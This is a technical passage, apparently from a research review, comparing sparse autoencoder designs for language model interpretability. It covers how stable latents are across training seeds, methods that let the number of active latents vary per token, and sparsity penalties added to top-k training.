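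Two or three retraining runs are enough to estimate the average rate at which thousands of latents reappear, but reliably labelling individual latents as stable takes tens of runs. With only two retrained SAEs, a latent that reappears in 50% of runs will appear in both a quarter of the time and look stable.

All three groups also fed every SAE the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the SAEs easier to match. Retraining with reshuffled data might bring back fewer latents than reported below.

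### Results on Llama and Pythia

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B and found that two SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. For Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents, the figure was 42%. Latents either had a close counterpart in the other SAE or were matched to one that was almost unrelated. The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more seeds were added. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

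Some of these orphans had convincing explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. That explanation had a detection score of 0.87, but the feature's cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A good explanation score proves little by itself, since SAEs trained on random networks can also get good scores. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

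SAEs trained with different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their latents when k or the number of latents was higher, and a larger fraction when training was longer. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared a larger fraction than top-k SAEs did, even at matched sparsity.

Percentages from different papers are hard to compare. Lim and colleagues trained top-k SAEs with 8,192 latents and k = 64 on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, and 64% of the latents reappeared in both of the other seeds. For ordinary top-k SAEs with twice as many latents on the same layer, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports under 10% when also counting decoder cosines above 0.7 as matches, and under 2% by Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. The difference in width probably doesn't explain such a large gap, so other training details must matter a lot.

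### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

In the most thorough measurement, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, on 1 billion tokens. They used one SAE as the anchor and checked whether each of its latents reappeared in the other 95. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, but few latents were near the average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

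They also trained other SAE designs on the same layer with the same number of latents.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Top-k | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
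| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains a single SAE to reconstruct well at several budgets.) Elsewhere, the paper reports 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable latents for what appears to be the same top-k set-up with k = 64, so small differences between rows mean little. The trend with k is more convincing because both columns move steadily in the same direction across all four values.

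At nearly equal L0, the top-k SAE with k = 64 explains 89.2% of the variance and 9.8% of its latents are unstable, while the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 explains 83.3% and 0.3% of its latents are unstable. The L1 penalty is associated with far fewer unstable latents but about one and a half times as much unexplained variance.

The L1-penalized ReLU SAE is still more stable than the top-k SAE when the two reconstruct activations about equally well, so its stability does not seem to come only from capturing less. In a rough comparison from the table, the top-k SAE with k = 32 explains 86.2% of the variance and has 5.3% unstable latents, while the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explains 85.6% and has 0.6%. However, the ReLU SAE needs nearly three times as many latents per token to reach this level of reconstruction.

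However, duplicate latents may make the ReLU SAEs look more stable than they are. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found many near-copies of the same direction in its ReLU SAEs. If an SAE contains five copies of one direction, all five can match a single latent in another run and count as stable. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their matching one to one and got nearly the same set of matched latents, but they report a single figure for this check rather than one for each SAE type.

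BatchTopK's results were almost identical to top-k's, so fixing k for each token does not appear to cause the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute it to the hard limit on active latents, whether the limit applies to a token or to a batch. That is plausible, but top-k and BatchTopK also lack the ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty. JumpReLU has a penalty and no hard limit, and at an explained variance of 0.902 it has about a third as many unstable latents as top-k, so either difference could be responsible. Adding a penalty to a top-k SAE while keeping the hard limit would be a more direct test than comparing any two rows in this table.

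Training on more data doesn't eliminate unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders with k = 64 on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off near 8%, while the share of stable features kept rising at a slowing rate.

Instability also depends on the model and the layer. With 16,384 latents, the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma-2-2b it was between 0.5% and 4.2% at the three layers tested.

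### Evidence that top-k can be stable

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) compared seven SAE designs on Pythia-160M and found top-k and BatchTopK the most consistent. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine between the latents of two top-k SAEs was about 0.80. But they tuned each design separately for consistency and did not hold L0 equal. Their ReLU SAE also had many latents that hardly ever fired, and these matched badly and lowered its average. Comparisons at matched L0 are more relevant to someone who has already chosen a budget, and in those comparisons L1 SAEs are more stable.

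Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect stability when k is small. If any 2k of the decoder directions are linearly independent, no activation vector has two different exact descriptions with k latents each. Two top-k SAEs that meet this condition and perfectly reconstruct the same sufficiently varied dataset must have learned the same directions, apart from order and scale.

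Real SAEs are far from meeting these conditions. They always leave some error, and the dataset in the theorem has k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. Even with 16 latents and k = 3, that is 940,800 examples. Still, the theorem suggests why a larger budget might cause problems. A space of d dimensions holds at most d independent directions, so uniqueness must fail once k exceeds d/2.

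Lim and colleagues tested values of k up to that limit on Pythia-70m, whose activation vectors have 512 entries. At k = 64 and k = 128, 64.2% and 55.7% of latents were stable, meaning they were present in both of the other seeds. At k = 256, only 3.4% were. Part of this drop was due to failed training, since 69% of the latents were dead, but only about 16% of the latents that fired reasonably often were stable. The gap remained when they set a separate matching threshold for each k, based on how similar unrelated latents are.

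### What the unstable latents do

If unstable latents contributed much to the reconstructions, a single SAE would be a poor basis for any claim about the model. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by masking latents, or setting them to zero before decoding. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they masked 4N unstable latents for every N stable ones, which more than makes up for the difference. They then measured explained variance and GPT-2's next-token loss when it ran on the reconstructions.

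Masking the unstable latents barely changed explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Explained variance fell and the loss rose far more when stable latents were masked, even though there were only a quarter as many of them.

The two groups also had different explanations. One typical unstable latent fires on words beginning with "Tor", while a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones.

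This is fairly reassuring for general use of an SAE, because the latents that fail to come back contribute little to the reconstruction. It is less reassuring for someone looking for a rare concept, because that concept's latent would probably fire rarely and explain little variance, and rare latents are the least reproducible. In Song and colleagues' top-k SAEs, the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

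Training dozens of SAEs to check one latent takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions came back more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. By combining this measure with five other statistics that take little compute, they could tell a stable latent from an unstable one 87% of the time when given one of each, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone. The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models and somewhat less well on GPT-2. Training it still requires one set of retrained SAEs.

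### Different directions in the same subspace

A latent that never reappears may still describe something real. Three perpendicular directions span a three-dimensional space, and so does any rotated set of three. One rotated set includes the diagonal of the original three, which has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them, so the 0.7 rule would count it as a new latent even though both sets span the same space. If nothing in the data favours one set over the other, the set a run learns depends on the random seed.

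Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability in GPT-2 is of this kind. They compared equal numbers of stable and unstable latents by effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of directions occupies, and found it was 59–65% of the full dimension for unstable latents and 80–81% for stable ones. The main directions of the unstable set in one SAE also captured the unstable set of another SAE almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their direction worked about equally well on an SAE from a different seed. So the unstable latents of different runs occupy much the same region, even though few of them match.

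However, the region is only relatively low-rank. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 entries, so an effective rank of 59–65% means roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction. The overlap is therefore informative only insofar as it exceeds this level or holds for the first few dimensions. This objection applies less to the classifier.

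To check that shared subspaces can cause instability, they built a synthetic dataset with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrestricted random directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each example was the sum of eight features at strength 1. In top-k SAEs trained with the correct k of 8, latents for the 80 unrestricted features came back in almost every run and matched the true directions. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 25% and matched the true features poorly, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

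This shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show that the mechanism explains the GPT-2 results. The effective ranks in GPT-2 imply far less crowding than twenty features in a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

If directions within a subspace are interchangeable, some latents might only appear stable. In a crowded region, an SAE could have a latent within 45 degrees of the anchor's by chance. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the matched latents fire. At k = 64 and k = 128, the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest latent in the other SAE had a correlation of at most 0.03. The stable latents in those SAEs therefore seem to be the same features learned again, not chance matches. Interchangeable directions may still explain the unstable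 latents.

### Building an SAE from latents that recur

Since training one SAE for longer leaves some latents unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues tried pooling the decoder directions of several independently trained top-k SAEs. They dropped any direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 directions with the highest reappearance rates and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

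The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. When it used the directions with the lowest rates instead, it did worse than an SAE trained from random weights on the same few tokens. A modest number of source SAEs was enough for stable latents to dominate the selection.

On SAEBench, the pooled SAE was slightly better than the ordinary one at sparse probing with one latent (0.673 against 0.656) and at automated explanations (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to erase a chosen concept. These differences are small, so they suggest only that selecting for stability did no obvious harm.

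Pooling shows that a dictionary can be both stable and accurate, at least on GPT-2 layer 7. However, it requires training every source SAE, and it does not show that a single training run can produce such a dictionary. Even the brief final training lowered the reappearance rates of some latents. This suggests that some seed-dependent directions help reduce the reconstruction loss, in which case a better optimiser or more data might not remove them.

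### Stability against a larger k

Larger budgets make top-k SAEs less stable. On GPT-2, the share of unstable features rose from 5.3% at k = 32 to 11.8% at k = 80. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia, as did Lim and colleagues. In the probing sweeps on Gemma and Llama, however, a k of about 200 worked best, so choosing k for stability means using a smaller value than probing performance would suggest.

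These results don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different models. Gemma-2-2b's vectors have 2,304 entries and GPT-2's have 768, so k = 200 in Gemma is about the same fraction of the dimension as k = 64 in GPT-2. Nobody has shown that the best k scales with dimension, but it would be equally rash to assume that the same k suits both models. Gerasimov and colleagues also found few unstable latents in Gemma, and they did not vary k on that model.

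If both trends hold on one model, part of the explanation may be that a larger budget adds weak, seed-dependent latents to a stable core. The GPT-2 table is evidence against this being the full explanation, because the number of stable latents also falls. All of the SAEs in the table have 16,384 latents, and the stable share drops from 61.9% at k = 32 to 49.9% at k = 80, which is about 2,000 fewer stable latents.

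Another possibility is that a small k produces latents that are reproducible but wrong. The data and the budget create the incentive to mix features, and both are the same for every seed, so every run could learn similar mixtures. High stability at k = 32 would then be weak evidence that the latents are good.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that consistency drops on synthetic data when k is either too small or too large, so the right k is the one where consistency peaks. If that held for GPT-2 layer 7, the best k there would be 32 or less. But their basic synthetic experiments choose the active features at random, without the correlations that caused mixing in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models. Mixtures are most likely to recur when features are correlated.

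Choi and colleagues come closest to measuring everything together. They trained SAEs with an L0 of about 32, 64 and 128 on GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, with three seeds each, and measured consistency, reconstruction and sparse probing. On synthetic data, consistency between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, across SAE designs and datasets. However, the top-k SAEs in that test had the correct average k, and the features again occurred independently. On real activations, their most consistent method, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, was no better for probing than ordinary top-k. At an L0 of about 128 on Pythia-160M, it scored 0.78 when probing with five latents, while ordinary top-k scored 0.80.

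To resolve the question, someone would need to repeat the sweep over k on one layer of one model and also measure reappearance rates. Training with 21 seeds at each of, say, k = 32, 80 and 200 would give every latent 20 chances to reappear, just enough to apply the 5% and 95% cut-offs. For each k, they would record explained variance, the number of dead latents and the similarity between decoder directions. They should run the probes three times, selecting from all latents, from the stable ones only, and from the unstable ones only.

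If the stable latents at k = 32 have directions unusually similar to one another and give poor probe accuracy, the small budget is probably producing the same mixtures in every run. If probes restricted to stable latents do as well as unrestricted ones at k = 200, the extra instability does little harm and the larger budget is the better choice. If the restricted probes do noticeably worse, the accuracy gained from the larger k comes from latents that another seed would not reproduce.

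Running the same comparison first on synthetic data with correlated features would take less compute. The true directions are known in such data, so one could check directly whether the latents that recur at a small k are features or mixtures of features.

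## Letting the number of active latents vary

Even a well-chosen k is the same for every token, though tokens differ greatly in complexity. Suppose one token needs 20 latents and another needs 108. With k = 64, a top-k SAE keeps 44 too many for the first and 44 too few for the second, while a total budget of 128 shared between them could fit both. Some methods therefore let the number of latents vary between tokens. Another method trains one SAE to work at many budgets.

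A shared budget is split correctly only if the latents the tokens need have the largest activations. Suppose the first token's activation vector is longer, so that 20 latents it doesn't need still reach 0.6, while the weakest 20 that the second token needs reach only 0.4. Keeping the 128 largest activations then gives the first token 40 latents and the second 88. Near-duplicate latents cause a similar problem, because several may activate strongly on a token that needs only one.

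Some evidence suggests that tokens differ systematically in how many latents they need. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the dimensionality of two language models' activations at each position in a text. This dimensionality rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly flat in artificial data whose statistics did not change over time. Later tokens therefore probably need more latents than early ones. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if k is smaller than the local dimension of the activations, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some inputs that lie very close together.

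### One penalty weight per token, or one for the batch

Top-k and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty in their loss, but Lubana and colleagues show that one can read both as if they did. Each method minimises reconstruction error under a constraint on L0. A standard way to handle a constraint is to turn it into a penalty whose weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, takes whatever value makes the constraint hold. Top-k has a constraint for every input, so each input i has its own weight λᵢ. BatchTopK has one constraint for a batch of n inputs, which therefore share a single λ. In simplified form, the two objectives are:

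$$\text{Top-k:}\quad \sum_i \left[\|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2 + \lambda_i\left(\|z_i\|_0 - k\right)\right]$$

$$\text{BatchTopK:}\quad \sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_i \|z_i\|_0 - nk\right)$$

Here ‖zᵢ‖₀ is the number of non-zero latents for input i. A latent is worth keeping only if it reduces the squared error by more than the weight. If the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length one, discarding an accurate activation a adds a² to the error, so the best choice is to keep every latent with a² above the weight.

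Take two tokens and k = 3:

| | Activations | Top-k keeps | Implied weight | BatchTopK keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token A | 3, 2, 0.2, 0.1 | 3, 2, 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 3, 2 |
| Token B | 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 | 3, 2, 1.5 | 1.44 to 2.25 | 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 |

Top-k keeps a latent that reduces token A's error by 0.04 and discards one that would reduce token B's by 1.44. BatchTopK discards the first and keeps the second, which is consistent with any shared weight between 0.04 and 1.44. The total squared error falls from 1.45 to 0.05, with six latents active across the two tokens in both cases.

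JumpReLU also has one weight for all inputs, but there the trainer sets it directly, whereas BatchTopK's weight follows from the chosen average L0.

This reading is only approximate for real SAEs because their directions overlap. It also describes only which latents BatchTopK keeps, and does not mean that BatchTopK trains the latents it discards.

### BatchTopK on language models

Bussmann and colleagues trained with batches of 4,096 tokens, so at k = 64 each step keeps the 262,144 largest activations in the batch. If the smallest activations kept in three batches were 0.41, 0.43 and 0.45, the inference threshold would be their average, 0.43.

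The resulting L0 is only approximately k. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) reports that BatchTopK used 3–6% fewer latents than its nominal k on Gemma-2-2B and 3–9% more on embeddings from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Comparisons at equal nominal k on the CLIP embeddings therefore slightly favour BatchTopK.

Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, training each SAE on 1 billion tokens. With k set to 16, 32 and 64, it reconstructed activations better than top-k on both models. On GPT-2, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU and did less damage to next-token predictions. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at all three values of k, but did less damage to predictions only at k = 16.

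The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with the fewest were mainly the markers that open each text, which carry little information. This confirms that the number varies between tokens in practice, but Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether the latents were easier to interpret.

Later comparisons suggest that BatchTopK improves reconstruction only slightly. In the SoftSAE experiments on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, top-k and BatchTopK differed by at most 0.003 in explained variance at five budgets from 20 to 320. The two methods also tied in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison. But BatchTopK adds little or no training time. The times reported in *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) differ by less than 1% between the two methods.

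### Predicting a budget for each input

BatchTopK never decides explicitly how many latents a token should have. AdaptiveK and SoftSAE predict that number from the activation vector.

AdaptiveK sets the number of active latents according to the predicted complexity of the text. The language model GPT-4.1-mini first scores 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 for complexity, using criteria such as vocabulary, sentence structure and the density of concepts. A linear probe then learns to predict this score from the activation vector of the passage's last token. A smooth S-shaped function converts the predicted score into a budget between 20 and 320, and an ordinary top-k step keeps that many latents. Training keeps the probe fixed for the first 90% of steps, then adjusts the probe and the SAE together.

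Yao and colleagues compared AdaptiveK with seven other designs and report that it had lower reconstruction error at equal sparsity on all eight language models tested. They also used RAVEL, a test of whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as the language spoken there. AdaptiveK scored 0.62 on Gemma-2-2B, well above top-k at similar sparsity. In sparse probing, it did slightly worse than Matryoshka SAEs.

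I would not rely on these comparisons, because every SAE had very little training. Each trained on only the last token of each passage, a total of 250,000 activation vectors. With batches of 2,048, that is about 122 training steps. On Gemma-2-2B, AdaptiveK explained 0.74 of the variance with an average of 214 active latents (another table gives 0.80 for what appears to be the same configuration). In the SoftSAE experiments, an ordinary top-k SAE with the same total number of latents explained 0.90 with k = 160 after roughly 150,000 steps.

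AdaptiveK's loss also includes an L1 penalty on the kept activations, divided by the length of the input vector. Yao and colleagues did not vary the penalty's weight in their hyperparameter tests, so the variable budget may not be the only reason for the improvement.

It is also unclear whether AdaptiveK would help with the two tokens at the start of this section, because its probe is trained to predict the complexity of a whole passage, and two tokens in the same passage might need very different numbers of latents. When Yao and colleagues applied it at different positions on Gemma-2-9B, the budget was 267 latents at the tenth token and 290 at the thousandth.

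Most of the extra work is in rating the passages, since the probe is a single dot product. AdaptiveK's reported training time was about 20% shorter than that of one top-k SAE. Yao and colleagues argue that AdaptiveK removes the need to train separate SAEs at several values of k, but whoever trains it still has to choose the range of k. Raising the upper limit from 320 to 640 increased the average budget from 214 to 415 and explained variance from 0.743 to 0.789.

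SoftSAE learns the budget from the reconstruction loss, without complexity ratings:

1. A small network reads the activation vector x and outputs a budget k̂, which need not be a whole number. The upper limit is twice the target average k.
2. A differentiable version of top-k gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to k̂. With k̂ = 2.4, the five latents in the first worked example might get weights of 0.98, 0.90, 0.40, 0.08 and 0.04, in order of activation.
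3. The SAE multiplies each activation by its weight before decoding. Since a small change in k̂ changes the weights smoothly, gradient descent can adjust the budget.
4. A penalty on the average of k̂ stops the network from using every latent:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\right)$$

The penalty is close to zero while the average is well below k and rises almost linearly above it. The constant β sets how sharp the bend is.

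In step 2, the third-ranked latent has a weight of 0.40, so it contributes to the reconstruction and gets a gradient. An ordinary top-k step with k = 2 would discard it. The weights also create a loophole, because the SAE can store information in latents with tiny but non-zero weights. Stępień and colleagues therefore fix the budget network near the end of training and switch to an ordinary top-k step, with k̂ rounded to a whole number. They use the same step at inference.

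SoftSAE was tested on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents. The absorption score in the table comes from a test of latents that should detect a word's first letter. It measures how much of that signal other latents carry instead, so a lower score is better.

| Target k | Explained variance: top-k | BatchTopK | SoftSAE | Absorption: top-k | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
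| 20 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.299 |
| 40 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.226 |
| 80 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| 160 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.891 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| 320 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.920 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.029 |

SoftSAE explained slightly less variance than top-k at every budget. It also used 5–10% fewer latents than the target, but this accounts for only part of the gap, judging from how top-k's explained variance changes with k. At k = 40 and above, SoftSAE had less absorption than top-k. Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than SoftSAE at every budget up to 160 (only 0.015 at k = 80), but they also explained less variance than top-k. On two tests that remove latents to erase a concept, SoftSAE beat top-k at k = 320 but not at k = 80.

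The best evidence that the learned budget rises with input complexity comes from images. Pictures of a single object on a plain background got small budgets, while pictures with several objects or written text got large ones. Blurring or removing parts of a complex picture lowered its budget. For language, Stępień and colleagues show only a few example sentences.

Training took about 6 hours on Gemma, compared with 2.5 hours for the other designs. The differentiable top-k step becomes a bottleneck at around 65,000 latents. The budget network also adds a layer as large as the encoder, and this layer has to run at inference too.

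A third approach, in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, replaces top-k with sparsemax. This function subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold for each input so that the results sum to one. An input with many similar scores therefore keeps more latents than an input with one dominant score. Most of the experiments use images. On GPT-2 small, sparsemax had the lowest reconstruction error, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the variable budget, because the comparison does not list how many latents each method used and the architecture changed as well. The baseline results were also erratic, with top-k's error rising from 0.014 to 0.059 and then falling to 0.010 as the number of latents doubled twice.

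### Using one SAE at several budgets

Someone studying a language model might want a short description of a token at first and a more complete one later. Top-k SAEs overfit to the k used in training, so changing k afterward is not a reliable way to get both descriptions from a single SAE.

A larger budget can increase the error. In the worked example with five latents, raising k from 2 to 3 adds latent 3, with the direction (0.8, −0.6), at its untrained activation of 0.9, and the squared error rises from 0.17 to 0.30. The same latent would have reduced the error at a strength of 0.38.

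When k is lowered after training, latents that usually rank near the bottom of the budget almost stop firing. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trained top-k and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 128 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and then reduced the budget to 64 and 32. Many more latents fired on fewer than one token in 100,000, and reconstruction was worse than in SAEs trained at those budgets.

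Their remedy, HierarchicalTopK, trains one SAE on every budget up to a maximum K. It ranks the latents by activation, reconstructs the input from the first latent, then from the first two, and so on, and averages the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2$$

Here x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the j largest activations. In the worked example, latent 1 alone leaves a squared error of 2.41, and latents 1 and 4 together leave 0.17, so the loss for K = 2 is 1.29. The user chooses a single k after training and applies it to every token, so the number of latents does not adapt to each one.

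On Gemma, a single HierarchicalTopK SAE with K = 128 and 65,536 latents reconstructed activations at least as well as separate top-k and BatchTopK SAEs trained at k = 32, 64 and 128. Explanations of its latents scored almost as well on detection at k = 128 as at k = 32, whereas top-k and BatchTopK SAEs trained at 128 tended to score lower than those trained at 32. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison, however, HierarchicalTopK was more stable than top-k but explained slightly less variance, so its advantage in reconstruction may not hold everywhere.

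The extra training time is negligible. A running sum gives all the reconstructions in one pass, and with optimised code a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for top-k. Balagansky and colleagues got equally good results when they included only every eighth budget in the loss.

Gao and colleagues use a simpler multi-k loss, which adds the reconstruction error at a second, larger budget to the error at k. This trains some of the activations that the smaller budget discards. The number of budgets to include depends on the range in which the SAE will be used. When Balagansky and colleagues included only budgets of 1, 64 and 128, reconstruction was clearly worse below 128 than with the full loss, but better above it.

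Training on small budgets could also encourage feature mixing. In the earlier example with two features, separate latents have no reconstruction error at k = 2 but an error of 0.30 at k = 1. HierarchicalTopK with K = 2 averages the error over both budgets, which gives separate latents a loss of 0.15. With suitable encoder biases, the mixed pair has an error of 0.05 at both budgets, so its average loss is 0.05. The loss is therefore lower for mixed latents even though K is large enough for separate ones. This calculation covers only two features. Balagansky and colleagues did not measure mixing on Gemma, and good detection scores would not rule it out.

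### Which remedy to choose

BatchTopK is the sensible default when tokens vary in complexity. It requires almost no extra computation and reconstructs language model activations about as well as top-k or better. SoftSAE might be worth trying when absorption matters more than reconstruction, but Matryoshka SAEs have better absorption results at most budgets. AdaptiveK should first be compared with other SAEs, with all of them fully trained and its L1 penalty removed.

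HierarchicalTopK has the best evidence for use at several budgets. Someone who already has a top-k SAE can let its L0 vary by replacing the top-k step with a fixed threshold. Balagansky and colleagues tried this on a top-k SAE trained with k = 64, and explained variance fell only from 0.858 to 0.851.

None of these remedies has been shown to prevent feature mixing on language models. BatchTopK and SoftSAE still need a target for the average number of active latents, and AdaptiveK needs a range for the number. The signs of mixing at low L0 in Gemma and Llama came from BatchTopK SAEs, so a flexible budget does not help enough when the average is too small. BatchTopK also leaves as many latents dependent on the random seed as top-k does, and it does not constrain the activations of latents it does not select.

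## Adding a sparsity penalty before the top-k selection

Jacquier and colleagues keep the ordinary top-k step and add a penalty that depends on the activations it discards. They tested two such penalties separately. The off-support penalty is an L1 penalty on only the discarded activations. The ratio penalty divides the L1 norm of all the activations, kept and discarded, by their L2 norm. Both generally made latents easier to interpret, but the experiments used only image models.

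### The loss

For each input xᵢ in a batch of N, aᵢ denotes the activations after the ReLU, and zᵢ denotes those that remain after the top-k step.

The training loss adds a penalty R, with weight λ, to the reconstruction error and the AuxK loss for dead latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux} + \lambda R$$

R is one of these two:

$$R_{off} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j \mu_j\,(a_{ij} - z_{ij}), \qquad R_{ratio} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\sum_j \mu_j a_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j a_{ij}^2}}$$

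Here aᵢⱼ is the activation of latent j on input i. A latent is batch-active if the top-k step keeps it for at least one input in the batch, and the mask μⱼ is 1 if latent j is batch-active and 0 otherwise. The values of a and z are equal for a kept latent, so the first penalty applies only to discarded activations. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary top-k SAE.

Suppose one input has activations (4, 3, 1, 1, 1), k = 2, and all five latents are batch-active. The top-k step keeps the 4 and the 3, so the off-support penalty is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The ratio penalty uses all five activations. They sum to 10 and their squares sum to 28, so the ratio is 10/√28, or about 1.89. If every activation doubles, the off-support penalty doubles to 6 and the ratio stays at 1.89.

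In code, either penalty adds a few lines to an ordinary top-k SAE:

```
a     = relu((x - b_pre) @ W_enc.T + b_enc)    # N inputs x m latents
z     = keep_top_k(a, k)                       # all other entries become 0
x_hat = z @ W_dec.T + b_pre

mask  = any(z > 0, over inputs)                # one entry per latent, no gradient

if off_support:
    R = mean(sum(mask * (a - z), over latents))
else:
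    v = mask * a
    R = mean(sum(v, over latents) / (norm(v, over latents) + 1e-8))

loss  = mean(sum((x - x_hat)^2, over dimensions)) + aux_loss / 32
if step > warmup_steps:
    loss = loss + lam * R
```

The constant 1e-8, which is not in the published formula, prevents division by zero on inputs that activate no latent. Each decoder column has a fixed length of one, as in an L1 SAE, so that rescaling can't lower the off-support penalty.

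### What the ratio measures

The square of the ratio is easier to interpret than the ratio. If m latents have the same activation and the rest are zero, the squared ratio is exactly m. For unequal activations, it gives an effective number of active latents. The five activations above give 100/28, or about 3.57, which is less than 5 because three of them are weak.

This count has long been used outside SAEs. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) proposes it for signals whose entries are never exactly zero, which makes counting non-zero entries useless. *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (2026) places the ratio in a family of entropy-based measures. Gao and colleagues used the squared ratio to estimate how many vocabulary tokens are affected by removing one latent.

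The penalty goes back to a sparsity measure that Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, defined for a vector with n entries:

$$\text{sparseness}(a) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|a\|_1/\|a\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Hoyer's sparseness equals 1 when a single entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries are equal. The five activations have a sparseness of 0.28. Hoyer held this value fixed while fitting the data, instead of adding it to the loss. Jacquier and colleagues penalise the plain ratio, which is more convenient here because the mask changes the number of latents from batch to batch. Adding 95 zeros to the five activations leaves the ratio at 1.89 but raises Hoyer's sparseness to 0.90.

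The ratio penalty compares the latents active on one input, while *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies a similar measure to one latent across many inputs.

### Which activations rise and which fall

The off-support penalty has a gradient of 1 for every positive discarded activation and 0 for every kept one. (These values and those below omit the factor of 1/N from averaging over the batch.) Gradient descent therefore lowers each positive discarded activation at the same rate, whatever its size, until it reaches zero.

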